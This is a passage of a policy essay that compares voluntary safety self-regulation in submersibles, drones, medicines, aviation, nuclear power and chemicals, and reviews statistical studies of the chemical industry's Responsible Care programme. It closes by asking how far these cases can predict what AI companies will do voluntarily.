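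Customers could not correct the mistake either. OceanGate exaggerated the second hull's testing record by including the first hull's 49 dives. Passengers signed waivers that described the *Titan* as experimental, but usually after they had paid and travelled to the port.

### What investigators asked for afterwards

The accident also hurt operators who had followed the industry's standards. The man quoted by Dockwalk had to explain to frightened customers how a classed submersible differed from the *Titan*. Because operators shared a reputation, the careful ones had a reason to want binding rules for everyone.

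In August 2025 the Coast Guard's investigators made 17 recommendations, which were then awaiting a decision by the head of the service, according to Marine Industry News. The most important would require any submersible built, owned or operated by an American company to meet a recognised classification society's standards if it carries anyone other than the owner. The investigators also wanted to stop submersibles from avoiding inspection as research vessels, and to review the guidance behind the 150-foot limit. In October the NTSB similarly found that the existing regulations and voluntary guidance had "enabled" OceanGate to operate unsafely, The Maritime Executive reports.

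The Transportation Safety Board of Canada made six recommendations in 2026. The Canadian government had issued a bulletin on passenger submersibles that April, but the board points out that such bulletins are not enforceable. Three years after the accident, the main proposals in both countries were still recommendations.

### What keeps a voluntary safeguard in place

DJI could introduce geofencing without negotiating with anyone, and its market share was so large that competitors could not take much business from it by omitting the safeguard. For the same reasons, it could remove geofencing from most of the market with a software update. An agreement among ten firms is harder to reach, but one firm's departure does not usually end the safeguard across the whole industry.

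Schumer's bill would have kept DJI from withdrawing its safeguard. DJI's voluntary adoption of the safeguard may have been part of the reason the bill failed, because legislators have less reason to require what the largest manufacturer already does. In the DNA industry, voluntary screening instead gave officials a method to build into federal policy. One difference is that many DNA suppliers came to want a binding rule, while DJI cited the lack of one as a reason to stop.

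Future victims usually can't bargain with a manufacturer, and nobody knows in advance who will receive a forged banknote. Central banks could bargain on those people's behalf because they are permanent institutions with money, expertise and their own strong interest in preventing the harm. They could approach the manufacturers, pay for the development and keep the system up to date for decades. Because this safeguard cost the manufacturers so little, the case does not show that they would accept an expensive one on the same terms.

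Submersible operators had no dominant firm or powerful sponsor. Their standard worked only as long as every operator carrying passengers cared what insurers, regulators and colleagues thought, since a company that didn't care could ignore it.

But OceanGate needed a support ship, and in 2023 it hired the *Polar Prince*, a Canadian vessel that was itself classed. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada wants the international guidelines to become compulsory for any crewed submersible that works with a Canadian support ship, even in international waters. Shipowners would then have a reason to ask for proof of compliance before agreeing to a charter, much as journal editors once checked papers on fission before printing them.

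## Industries that organised after a disaster: medicines, aviation, nuclear power and chemicals

OceanGate ignored a standard that other submersible operators had followed for decades. In medicines, aviation, nuclear power and chemicals, important standards did not exist or were not binding until after an accident. These industries provide much of the evidence that companies wait for harm before adopting safety measures, and that evidence is strongest where somebody already knew how to prevent the accident.

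| Disaster | Remedy available beforehand | Main change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide poisonings, 1937 | Animal tests of the finished medicine | Companies must submit evidence of safety before selling a drug |
| Thalidomide, 1957–61 | Tests on pregnant animals, though these might have missed the harm | Companies must also prove that a drug works |
| Grand Canyon air collision, 1956 | Radar control of more airspace | One federal agency controls civil and military traffic |
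| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Clearer instructions to reactor operators | Nuclear plants inspect one another |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Safety equipment that the plant owned but was not running | Chemical associations make a safety code compulsory for members |

### Medicines

In 1937 American doctors were prescribing sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as tablets and powder. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid version, and its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test whether it was poisonous. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

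Scientists had already published evidence that diethylene glycol was toxic, and a few animal tests would have revealed the danger, but no law required testing. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, counts the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 among regulations that failed to prevent harm. The act dealt mainly with impure products and false labels. Officials could seize Massengill's medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

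The victims were the company's own customers, so it had a reason to protect them, but a firm that does not suspect a danger sees no benefit in even a cheap test. Patients could not tell a safe medicine from a dangerous one, so careful manufacturers gained little advantage over their competitors.

A bill to replace the 1906 act had been before Congress since 1933, and parts of the industry had fought it. The poisonings led Congress to pass the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938. The act required a company to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object in time, the company could start selling the drug.

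That law limited the next disaster in the United States. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women in Europe and elsewhere took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations, such as missing or shortened limbs, in an estimated 10,000 or more babies. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the American application at the FDA from September 1960, refused to approve it. She was first worried by reports of nerve damage in patients, and then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The FDA later counted 17 affected American children. Some of their mothers had taken tablets that the American distributor gave to more than 1,000 doctors for trials.

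In other cases, it is less clear whether a known remedy would have prevented the harm. Some drug companies were testing new products on pregnant animals in the 1950s, but rats and mice are fairly resistant to thalidomide's effects. Researchers reproduced the typical malformations in rabbits only after doctors had warned about the drug. A careful company could have run a standard test and found no sign of harm, although it could also have advised pregnant women not to take a drug that nobody had studied in pregnancy.

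Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove through well-controlled studies that a new drug worked and to get FDA approval before selling it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the industry since 1959, mainly over high prices and misleading claims, and his bill had been losing support before the thalidomide disaster helped it pass. The new requirement to prove effectiveness would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug did work as a sedative.

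### Aviation

Many pilots died in the early years of American aviation, when planes carried very few passengers. More than 30 died flying mail for the Post Office between 1918 and 1927. The federal government did not at first license pilots or aircraft. Industry leaders believed aviation could not reach its commercial potential until flying became safer, so they asked for federal rules. The Air Commerce Act of May 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, writing traffic rules and running navigation aids.

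Crashes had already killed people when the industry acted, but passenger travel was still tiny, and most of the people the rules would protect had never flown. American airlines carried fewer than 6,000 passengers in 1926 and about 173,000 in 1929. The act was only partly responsible for this growth, which Charles Lindbergh's Atlantic flight in 1927 and government mail contracts also encouraged.

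Aviation companies had a strong motive to make flying safer because frightened customers could take the train. A careful airline could not remove that fear on its own if the public associated flying with stunt pilots and crashes, but federal rules applied to careless operators too.

Small groups of airlines could also coordinate. In 1935 the main airlines flying between Newark, Cleveland and Chicago agreed to manage their traffic jointly, and that December they opened a control centre at Newark. The federal government took over the work the following year.

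By the 1950s, air traffic control had not kept up with the growth in air traffic. On 30 June 1956, a TWA airliner and a United airliner collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both were flying outside controlled airspace, where pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft.

In 1948 a committee of airline, military and government specialists had recommended a national air traffic control system using radar. It would have cost more than $1 billion, and Congress had not provided enough money to build it quickly. After the collision the government began a $250 million upgrade. Two more collisions in 1958, both between airliners and military jets, helped persuade Congress to create the Federal Aviation Agency, with authority over civil and military traffic.

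The airlines did not reject a safeguard in this case. A national radar network would have protected everyone who flew, including the armed forces, but no single airline could have built one or made military pilots follow its instructions. Aviation offers some support to both sides, because the industry sought regulation unusually early, but the government waited for a disaster before paying for a remedy experts had already described.

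### Nuclear power before Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry tried to anticipate a major accident from the beginning. In 1957, before any commercial reactor had had a serious accident, the US Atomic Energy Commission published a study of the worst accident its experts considered possible at a large reactor. They estimated that it could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage.

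Designers responded with emergency cooling systems and containment buildings, thick steel and concrete shells meant to hold radioactive material if the reactor failed. Utilities responded by refusing to build plants without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act solved this problem by providing $560 million for each accident, including $60 million from private insurers, and capping liability at that total, which was 8 per cent of the worst estimated damage.

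The private insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, it employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges higher premiums to those that do badly. The paper also cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation per reactor. A government-commissioned report in 1975 had estimated once in 20,000 years. With about 70 reactors running, the insurers' figure implies an accident every six years, and the government report's figure implies one every 290 years. A later review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

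This comparison may overstate how well the insurers judged the risk. The 1981 study came out after Three Mile Island, so the premiums may already have reflected the accident. Insurers also add a margin for profit and uncertainty, which raises the risk implied by their premiums. In any case, their involvement did not prevent the accident.

On 28 March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and cooling water escaped. An indicator light misled the operators into thinking the valve had closed. Believing the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

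Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in September 1977, after the same kind of valve stuck open. Their reactor was running at low power, so they had time to recover. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company in early 1978 to send its customers clearer instructions. The operators at Three Mile Island had still not received them more than a year later.

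The instructions would have cost almost nothing, so expense cannot explain the failure. Nobody was responsible for making sure that a lesson from one plant reached the others. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history of nuclear safety after the accident, officials recall that each utility behaved like an "island unto itself".

### How nuclear plants came to police one another

President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Three decades later, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described its methods in detail.

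As of 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and a week or two reviewing their findings. Engineers who worked at other plants could recognise problems that an outsider might miss and take good ideas back to their own plants.

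INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a 5 meant the plant's problems were serious enough to shut it down. At a larger dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. Between 10 and 15 per cent of sites received a 3 or 4, so a poor grade was unusual enough to be embarrassing.

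The executives cared about one another's grades because their plants shared a reputation, which made them, in Rees's phrase, "hostages of each other". Successful utilities therefore had a reason to lend staff to struggling ones.

Insurance gave utilities a financial reason to earn good INPO grades and remain members. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the utilities' mutual insurer, covers damage to their plants and losses when a plant cannot run. It charged less for sites with top INPO grades. A utility that left INPO had to show that it had arranged equally good oversight, and would probably have lost its cover. None had left by 2010. INPO was therefore harder to leave than a professional society, which Stockton Rush of OceanGate could leave without penalty.

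From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. An INPO panel condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

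The episode established INPO's authority, but peer pressure had failed for more than two years before the regulator stepped in. INPO could threaten a stubborn company because the NRC could close the company's plant. INPO kept its grades from the public but met the NRC four times a year and reported serious problems at particular plants.

INPO also cost little compared with a serious accident. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor, while cleaning up Three Mile Island cost roughly $1 billion. It matched industry salaries, which government agencies often cannot do, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

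The nuclear power industry's safety record improved. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s, and gives the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) part of the credit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after 1979 and operators gained experience, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

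Some critics think both bodies were too lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. After a two-year investigation, the watchdog group POGO accused the NRC of letting significant safety problems persist for years, in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999). If POGO is right, the threat of NRC action behind INPO's advice was weaker than INPO's admirers assume.

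A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. After the accident, the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and embarrassing information about both began to emerge. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle out of court. The settlement protected the industry's image but may have kept useful information from the public.

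The same paper, whose author works for a company that insures AI, argues that mutual insurers prevent losses better than insurers owned by outside investors. It notes that Three Mile Island happened when operators had liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, before NEIL existed. The comparison is weak evidence because some utilities had owned another mutual, Nuclear Mutual Limited, since 1973, and it had not led to anything like INPO. NEIL also arrived at about the same time as INPO and stricter federal rules.

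Electric utilities behaved differently without a strong regulator. After political opposition blocked government rules on coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations, the industry adopted a voluntary plan and federal regulators reduced their involvement. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also ran nuclear plants under INPO's supervision.

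### Bhopal and the founding of Responsible Care

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid used to make pesticides, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction released a cloud of gas that killed thousands of people in the surrounding neighbourhoods. Union Carbide has said the water got in through sabotage, but other investigators have blamed poor maintenance.

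Whoever was right, the plant had equipment that could have reduced the danger, but it was not in use. Managers had shut down the refrigeration system meant to keep the tank cool, and the flare tower for burning escaping gas was out of service. American engineers from the company had warned of serious safety problems after an inspection in 1982. The plant was losing money, and managers were cutting staff and maintenance. Most of the victims lived near the plant and were not its customers.

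Responsible Care, the chemical industry's best-known safety programme, began in Canada five years before the Bhopal disaster, although it is often described as a response to that disaster. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, trace it to a series of accidents abroad, such as the 1976 release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy, and to the industry's discovery that the public did not distinguish between companies. Dow Canada found that people living within six kilometres of its plants had specific opinions about Dow, while those farther away judged it by the reputation of the whole industry.

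In 1979 the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association adopted a non-binding, one-page statement of good intentions. About a dozen members signed it in 1983, after the extent of the contamination at Love Canal, a chemical dump in New York State, became clearer. Others refused, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use the statement to decide whether a company had been careful enough. Some also worried about competition law, although the authorities twice gave the association a favourable opinion.

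Bhopal and a poll showing widespread public distrust led the association in 1984 to make the statement a condition of membership and to ask companies to audit the safety of their plants. It later turned the statement into six codes with 152 separate elements, covering activities from research to waste disposal. A panel of 12 outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, reviewed the drafts. Outside checks on whether companies followed the codes began only in 1994.

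The main American chemical industry association made Responsible Care compulsory in 1989. Nash writes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that companies at first had no deadline for meeting the codes, and only a consultant knew how each was doing. In 1996 the association set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving a board committee the names of companies that were falling behind. Statistical studies have tried to determine whether the programme reduced accidents.

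A few Canadian chemical companies had made a public commitment before Bhopal, which weakens the claim that industries act only after a disaster. But harm had already begun elsewhere in their industry, and the companies had not yet agreed to anything enforceable.

### Why disasters move firms

None of these disasters made the remedy cheaper. They changed what companies expected to lose without it.

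The change came partly because an accident that had just happened was much harder to dismiss than an estimate of once in 20,000 years. In 1975 Congress had amended the Price-Anderson Act so that all nuclear operators would share the cost of an accident too large for the responsible plant's insurance. This gave them a direct financial interest in one another's safety, but they built no effective system of self-regulation until four years later, after Three Mile Island. They would have to pay only if there was a major accident, and most of them probably thought that too unlikely to plan for.

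Disasters also showed companies how much they could lose through another company's mistake. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports that after each chemical accident, share prices fell at companies with similar operations, whoever was at fault, which suggests that investors were in effect judging these companies by a shared reputation.

The threat of regulation became more credible at the same time. Canadian chemical executives had watched rules multiply in the United States and hoped that a voluntary programme would spare them similar rules. The nuclear industry already had a regulator, but it faced the prospect of much stricter regulation.

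Lost demand is harder to measure. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, counts 237 American nuclear plants ordered between 1965 and 1978, of which utilities cancelled 97. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity use had already led utilities to abandon many projects before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident did not cause all these cancellations. Aviation leaders in the 1920s had responded to concern about lost demand without waiting for a famous accident.

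These pressures do not always lead companies to organise. Of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States, Nash found only about seven with codes of environmental practice. These were mostly in industries the public distrusted, and several had a few very large firms that could pay to write a code. She notes that drug companies felt no need for one, partly because patients experience the benefits of medicines directly. This may help explain why reform of the drug industry after 1937 and 1961 came mainly through legislation.

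### Precautions that came earlier

These industries took some precautions before people died. Nuclear designers built containment before any commercial reactor needed it, and there is good evidence that it helped. At Three Mile Island, the containment building clearly kept most of the radioactive material inside. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had no comparable building, and its explosion in 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe, although the reactor designs and the accidents also differed in other ways.

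Containment buildings are a successful example of acting before harm, and an expensive one, because the building is a large part of a plant. But firms did not act alone. The government promoted nuclear power, licensed each reactor and reviewed its design, so a utility could not save money by leaving the building out.

Before these disasters, the precautions were mostly equipment, such as containment buildings, cooling systems and flare towers. The industries were much worse at checking that the equipment was working and at sharing what one plant had learned with the others. Babcock & Wilcox's engineers understood the Davis-Besse near miss, and Union Carbide's inspectors had seen the problems at Bhopal, but neither group could get anyone to act on the danger.

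## Statistical studies of voluntary safety programmes

Researchers have probably studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, more closely than any other such programme. Hundreds of chemical companies signed up, but signing up does not show that they changed anything inside their plants. Researchers could compare members with non-members because most American chemical companies stayed outside the trade association that required its members to take part.

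### Pollution at members' plants

The best-known comparison is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), which examined 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. Federal law required these plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how small a spill would trigger an emergency response, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and treated a plant as dirty if it released more than predicted.

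Large companies, companies that mainly made chemicals and companies with well-known names were the most likely to be members. Olson's theory would predict this, because these companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted more than others in their branch were also more likely to belong. One explanation is adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts poor performers because they gain the most from its good name. Another is that heavier polluters have the most to learn from cleaner companies.

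Members did not clean up faster than non-members, and in the simplest comparison they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies and between plants. This check provides limited evidence because it can detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left after 1990.

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members cut their emissions faster than before, while members kept cutting at about the same pace. One possible reason is that the programme shifted outside attention to companies that had not joined.

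King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. Members assessed their own progress, and the codes required them to reduce waste but set no amount. The association had never expelled a company for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A poor performer could join, cite its membership after an accident or in a lawsuit, and change very little. The nuclear industry's inspectors, by contrast, were backed by a regulator that could shut down a plant.

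They also point out that chemical companies, unlike the fishers Ostrom studied, were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can improve without reducing pollution.

The result is open to question because members may have reported their emissions more carefully or employed fewer people for the same output, either of which would have made them look dirtier than they were. If so, they may have progressed more slowly partly because they had fewer easy improvements left.

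### Separating the programme from the companies that joined it

Researchers can try to separate the programme's effect from the selection effect with an instrumental variable, a factor that makes a company more likely to join but has no other connection with the outcome. This is a little like using a coin toss to choose which companies to encourage to join.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explain their choice with the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, even though that plant faces no local pressure. The researchers can therefore use pressure in New Jersey to help estimate the effect of membership in Louisiana.

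The version they published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase would cancel nearly four years of that decline. This could happen because, as King and Lenox had suggested, a company that joins faces less outside pressure and may then put less effort into cutting pollution.

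The Dow argument fails if a company's plants learn from one another, because the clean-up in New Jersey would then reduce pollution in Louisiana directly. But such learning would make the programme look more effective than it was, so it cannot explain an increase in pollution. The size of the increase is less certain. In an earlier draft, with 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no change on average in pollution per employee, and a rise of 7 to 9 per cent in only some versions of the analysis. They found no evidence in either version of the paper that the programme reduced pollution overall.

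### Accidents at members' plants

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reported a much more favourable result for accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted 304 accidents at work that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Members had more of these accidents than non-members, but they also ran larger and more hazardous plants. The study's instrumental variable was the share of a company's toxic releases that federal law classed as hazardous air pollutants. A company with a large share had to install equipment to burn or absorb these gases whether or not it joined, so it could meet the programme's pollution commitment at little extra cost and gain good publicity by joining. This equipment does not prevent workers from falling or tanks from bursting, so the share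 should affect accidents only through membership.

The researchers also used a simpler method called matching. It pairs each member's plant with a non-member's plant that seems about equally likely to belong to the programme, based on recorded characteristics such as size, and compares their accident rates.

| Method | Effect of membership on accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Direct comparison of all members with all non-members | 0.47 more |
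| Matching | 0.66 fewer |
| Instrumental variable | 2.99 fewer (a fall of 69.3 per cent) |

Matching can adjust only for recorded differences. If members' plants had older pipework or riskier processes that do not appear in the data, the non-member plants matched with them were safer to begin with, and the method understates what the programme achieved. An instrumental variable can also deal with hidden differences, but only if it has no link with accidents except through programme membership. This version of the method also assumes that the hidden differences follow a particular statistical pattern.

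There are reasons to doubt the larger figure. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard, and the apparent effect on fatal accidents was not significant even at that level. The larger figure also implies that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants.

A second estimate from the same model is even less plausible. It covers only accidents that involved process safety (such as leaks, fires and explosions) or breaches of rules related to the programme's codes. The model estimates that members would have had 6.70 of these per 100 plants a year without the programme. But these are a subset of all accidents, so their rate cannot be higher than the rate for all accidents, 4.31.

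Finger and Gamper-Rabindran calculate that the programme prevented $800 million in property damage a year using the larger estimate and $180 million using the smaller one. Both methods suggest that membership made plants safer, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain because it depends heavily on the method.

Some features of the programme could plausibly have reduced accidents. Chief executives had to sign an annual report on safety, and at regional meetings those from leading companies pressed those from companies that were behind. Plants also had to audit themselves. None of this needed much new equipment, and once senior managers paid attention, workers had their own reasons to cooperate.

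### Whether outside certification helped

Independent auditors should have improved the programme if its weakness was that nobody checked on members. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, telephoned 192 plants owned by members and asked nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered all nine questions. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but when the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

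From 2005 the association required its members to be certified by an independent auditor every three years. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, tested the effect on accidents at 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010. They measured the change in the accident rate at members' plants after 2005 and subtracted the change at other chemical plants over the same years. This removes the effect of anything that affected the whole industry, such as a recession.

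The study found no significant effect of certification on accidents. Its central estimate was a rise of 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, with a margin of error of about 0.5. Members averaged 0.81 accidents per 100 plants a year, so certification could have cut the rate by half without the study detecting it. The data included only 150 accidents. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) reached the same result with a smaller sample of 1,136 plants.

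Li and colleagues also repeated the earlier test of the whole programme, using data from the later years, and again found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggest that the gains came early and then levelled off, or that the rest of the industry caught up. A federal standard for preventing chemical accidents had applied to both members and non-members since 1992. Li and colleagues think precautions against accidents are cheap and in a plant's own interest, so an auditor adds little.

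Another possibility is that the early gains were smaller than Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated. In the later data, a company's share of hazardous air pollutants did not significantly predict whether the company belonged to the programme. An instrumental variable that does not predict membership cannot be used to estimate the programme's effect, although this one may have been a stronger predictor in the earlier years.

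Outside audits do not seem to have reduced pollution either. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covers 821 plants and reports that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. A 2013 draft of the paper had reported that certification cut members' emissions, and Li and colleagues relied on that draft when they argued in 2014 that outside checks help where a programme is failing.

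### What the programme did for share prices

Companies kept supporting Responsible Care through the 1990s, even though it was not reducing their pollution. Barnett and King offered an explanation in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). Using a sample of 735 companies, they studied how 92 accidents that injured or killed people between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies with chemical operations. They excluded Bhopal because it was so extreme.

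The researchers first estimated how each company's shares usually moved with the stock market, using roughly the previous year's prices. They then added up the differences between actual and expected returns over the five days after an accident. If a share that normally follows the market falls by 2 per cent while the market stays level, the accident is a likely cause, provided nothing else happened to the company that week.

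| Period | Average loss at other companies in the same branch after an accident |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–84) | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and the programme (1985–89) | About 1.1% |
| After the programme began (1990–2000) | Negligible |

After Bhopal, an ordinary accident at one plant cost rival companies more than three times as much as before. These losses ended around the time the programme began.

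Other things changed around 1990, including the law, and memories of Bhopal were fading, but Barnett and King found no sign that the passage of time alone explained the result. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the trade association did more damage to other companies' share prices than an accident at a non-member. Afterwards that extra damage disappeared, even when they allowed for differences between years. Their figures explain no more than about 2 per cent of the movement in share prices, which is normal because many other kinds of news affect a company.

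Non-members gained as much protection as members. Outsiders also shared the benefit without contributing in the ten-firm example, but in this case enough companies stayed in to keep the programme going. Barnett and King could not explain why. One suggestion is that chemical companies buy much of their material from one another, so large companies could act as anchor firms and press their suppliers to take part.

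The programme could have calmed investors without making any plant safer. Its first code dealt with informing the public. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. After visiting an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had his earlier fears. Someone who already knows what a plant does may learn less from an accident there and be less inclined to blame the whole industry. Barnett and King did not measure this outreach, so this explanation remains their best guess.

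If they are right, the programme inadvertently removed a motive for chemical companies to police one another, because a rival's accident no longer hurts a company's share price. The same motive led nuclear utilities to police one another.

### Voluntary schemes in other industries

Li and colleagues also reviewed research on other voluntary schemes, and the results are just as mixed. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals. Several studies found that it reduced pollution, while several others found no effect. Ski resorts that joined the Sustainable Slopes scheme performed no better than those that did not. The evidence is more favourable for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires an outside audit.

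The better results of certified companies may be a selection effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification* (Foster and Gutierrez, 2016), a study of Mexico's Clean Industry Program, found that plants which could comply cheaply were more likely to seek a certificate. The authorities seem to have used the certificates to decide where to send inspectors, and inspections became more frequent and better targeted. A voluntary scheme can therefore help a regulator find less compliant companies, even if its members would have complied without it.

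*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines OHSAS 18001, a voluntary standard for health and safety at work. American workplaces with the certificate tended to be safer than others, and the standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries than comparable ones without it. The certificate can therefore help a customer identify the safer of two suppliers, whether or not certification makes suppliers safer.

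Responsible Care attracted dirtier companies, whereas the Mexican scheme and OHSAS 18001 attracted better ones, most likely because their entry requirements differed. A careless company would have to spend a lot to pass a real inspection, but until 2005 it could meet Responsible Care's requirements largely by vouching for itself. This may also explain why the audits introduced in 2005 made so little difference. They began 15 years after the members had joined, and they checked whether a company had a management system, not how much it polluted.

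### Safety that pays and safety that does not

The favourable result for accidents and the unfavourable one for pollution are compatible if companies respond to voluntary programmes mainly where it serves their own interests. Accidents at work cause the firm large losses and are often cheap to prevent, so a programme that draws managers' attention to them may be enough. Reducing pollution usually means buying equipment or redesigning a process, and the benefit goes to the neighbours. Some of the chemicals on the federal list were not legally restricted, and peer pressure did not make companies pay to reduce their pollution.

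Finger and Gamper-Rabindran interpret their two studies this way too, and they conclude that self-regulation works best as an addition to government rules. Their interpretation fits the theory well, but it depends on an accident effect of very uncertain size. The studies also provide little evidence about the accidents that matter most to outsiders, because they counted accidents that killed or injured people at work, and nearly all of these were small. A programme could reduce falls and burns without making a gas cloud over a town any less likely, and such disasters are too rare for anyone to measure a programme's effect on them.

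None of this research tests whether companies will act before harm occurs. The American programme began in a mature industry after Bhopal, and Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe such a disaster as the "stick" behind a voluntary programme. Members and non-members had both seen what an accident could do, and both answered to the same regulators. The studies therefore estimate what a programme adds when companies already fear an accident and the law already requires a good deal of them. An industry that has had no disaster lacks that fear, so its voluntary programmes might well achieve less. But a programme that starts early could set strict entry conditions before careless companies have joined and gained a say in the rules.

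Researchers would struggle to find out which of these happens. In an industry with only a few companies, nearly all of them tend to join a programme at about the same time, which leaves no outsiders for comparison. A study of this kind on the leading AI companies' safety promises would face that problem. King and Lenox could study the chemical industry only because it had many companies and the law made each plant publish its emissions. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

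## How far cases from other industries apply to AI

The leading AI companies are too few to compare statistically, so people trying to predict their behavior rely heavily on analogies with other industries.

### What a sound analogy needs

An analogy supports a prediction about AI only if AI shares the features that caused the outcome in the earlier industry. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes two cases from genetic engineering that looked alike but ended differently. In 1974 biologists asked one another to postpone some recombinant DNA experiments, and everyone complied. Four decades later, after the gene-editing tool CRISPR was invented, scientists called for a similar pause on editing human embryos that would grow into children. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first babies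 with edited genomes. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him.

Both pauses concerned genetic engineering, so the technology alone cannot explain why only one held. Vermeer points out that the biologists of the 1970s were a fairly small group discussing narrow technical risks. Embryo editing involved more people, larger commercial interests and ethical disputes that experts could not settle. Expecting AI companies to hold back as the 1970s biologists did requires evidence that AI resembles those biologists' field in these respects.

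Regulation may also be part of the reason some industries are safe. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, governments commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, developers must show that their products are safe enough, and outside inspectors check them repeatedly. Özcan found that AI companies mostly governed themselves. The safety of modern airliners is therefore weak evidence about what AI companies will do voluntarily.

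### Why past cases are a distorted sample

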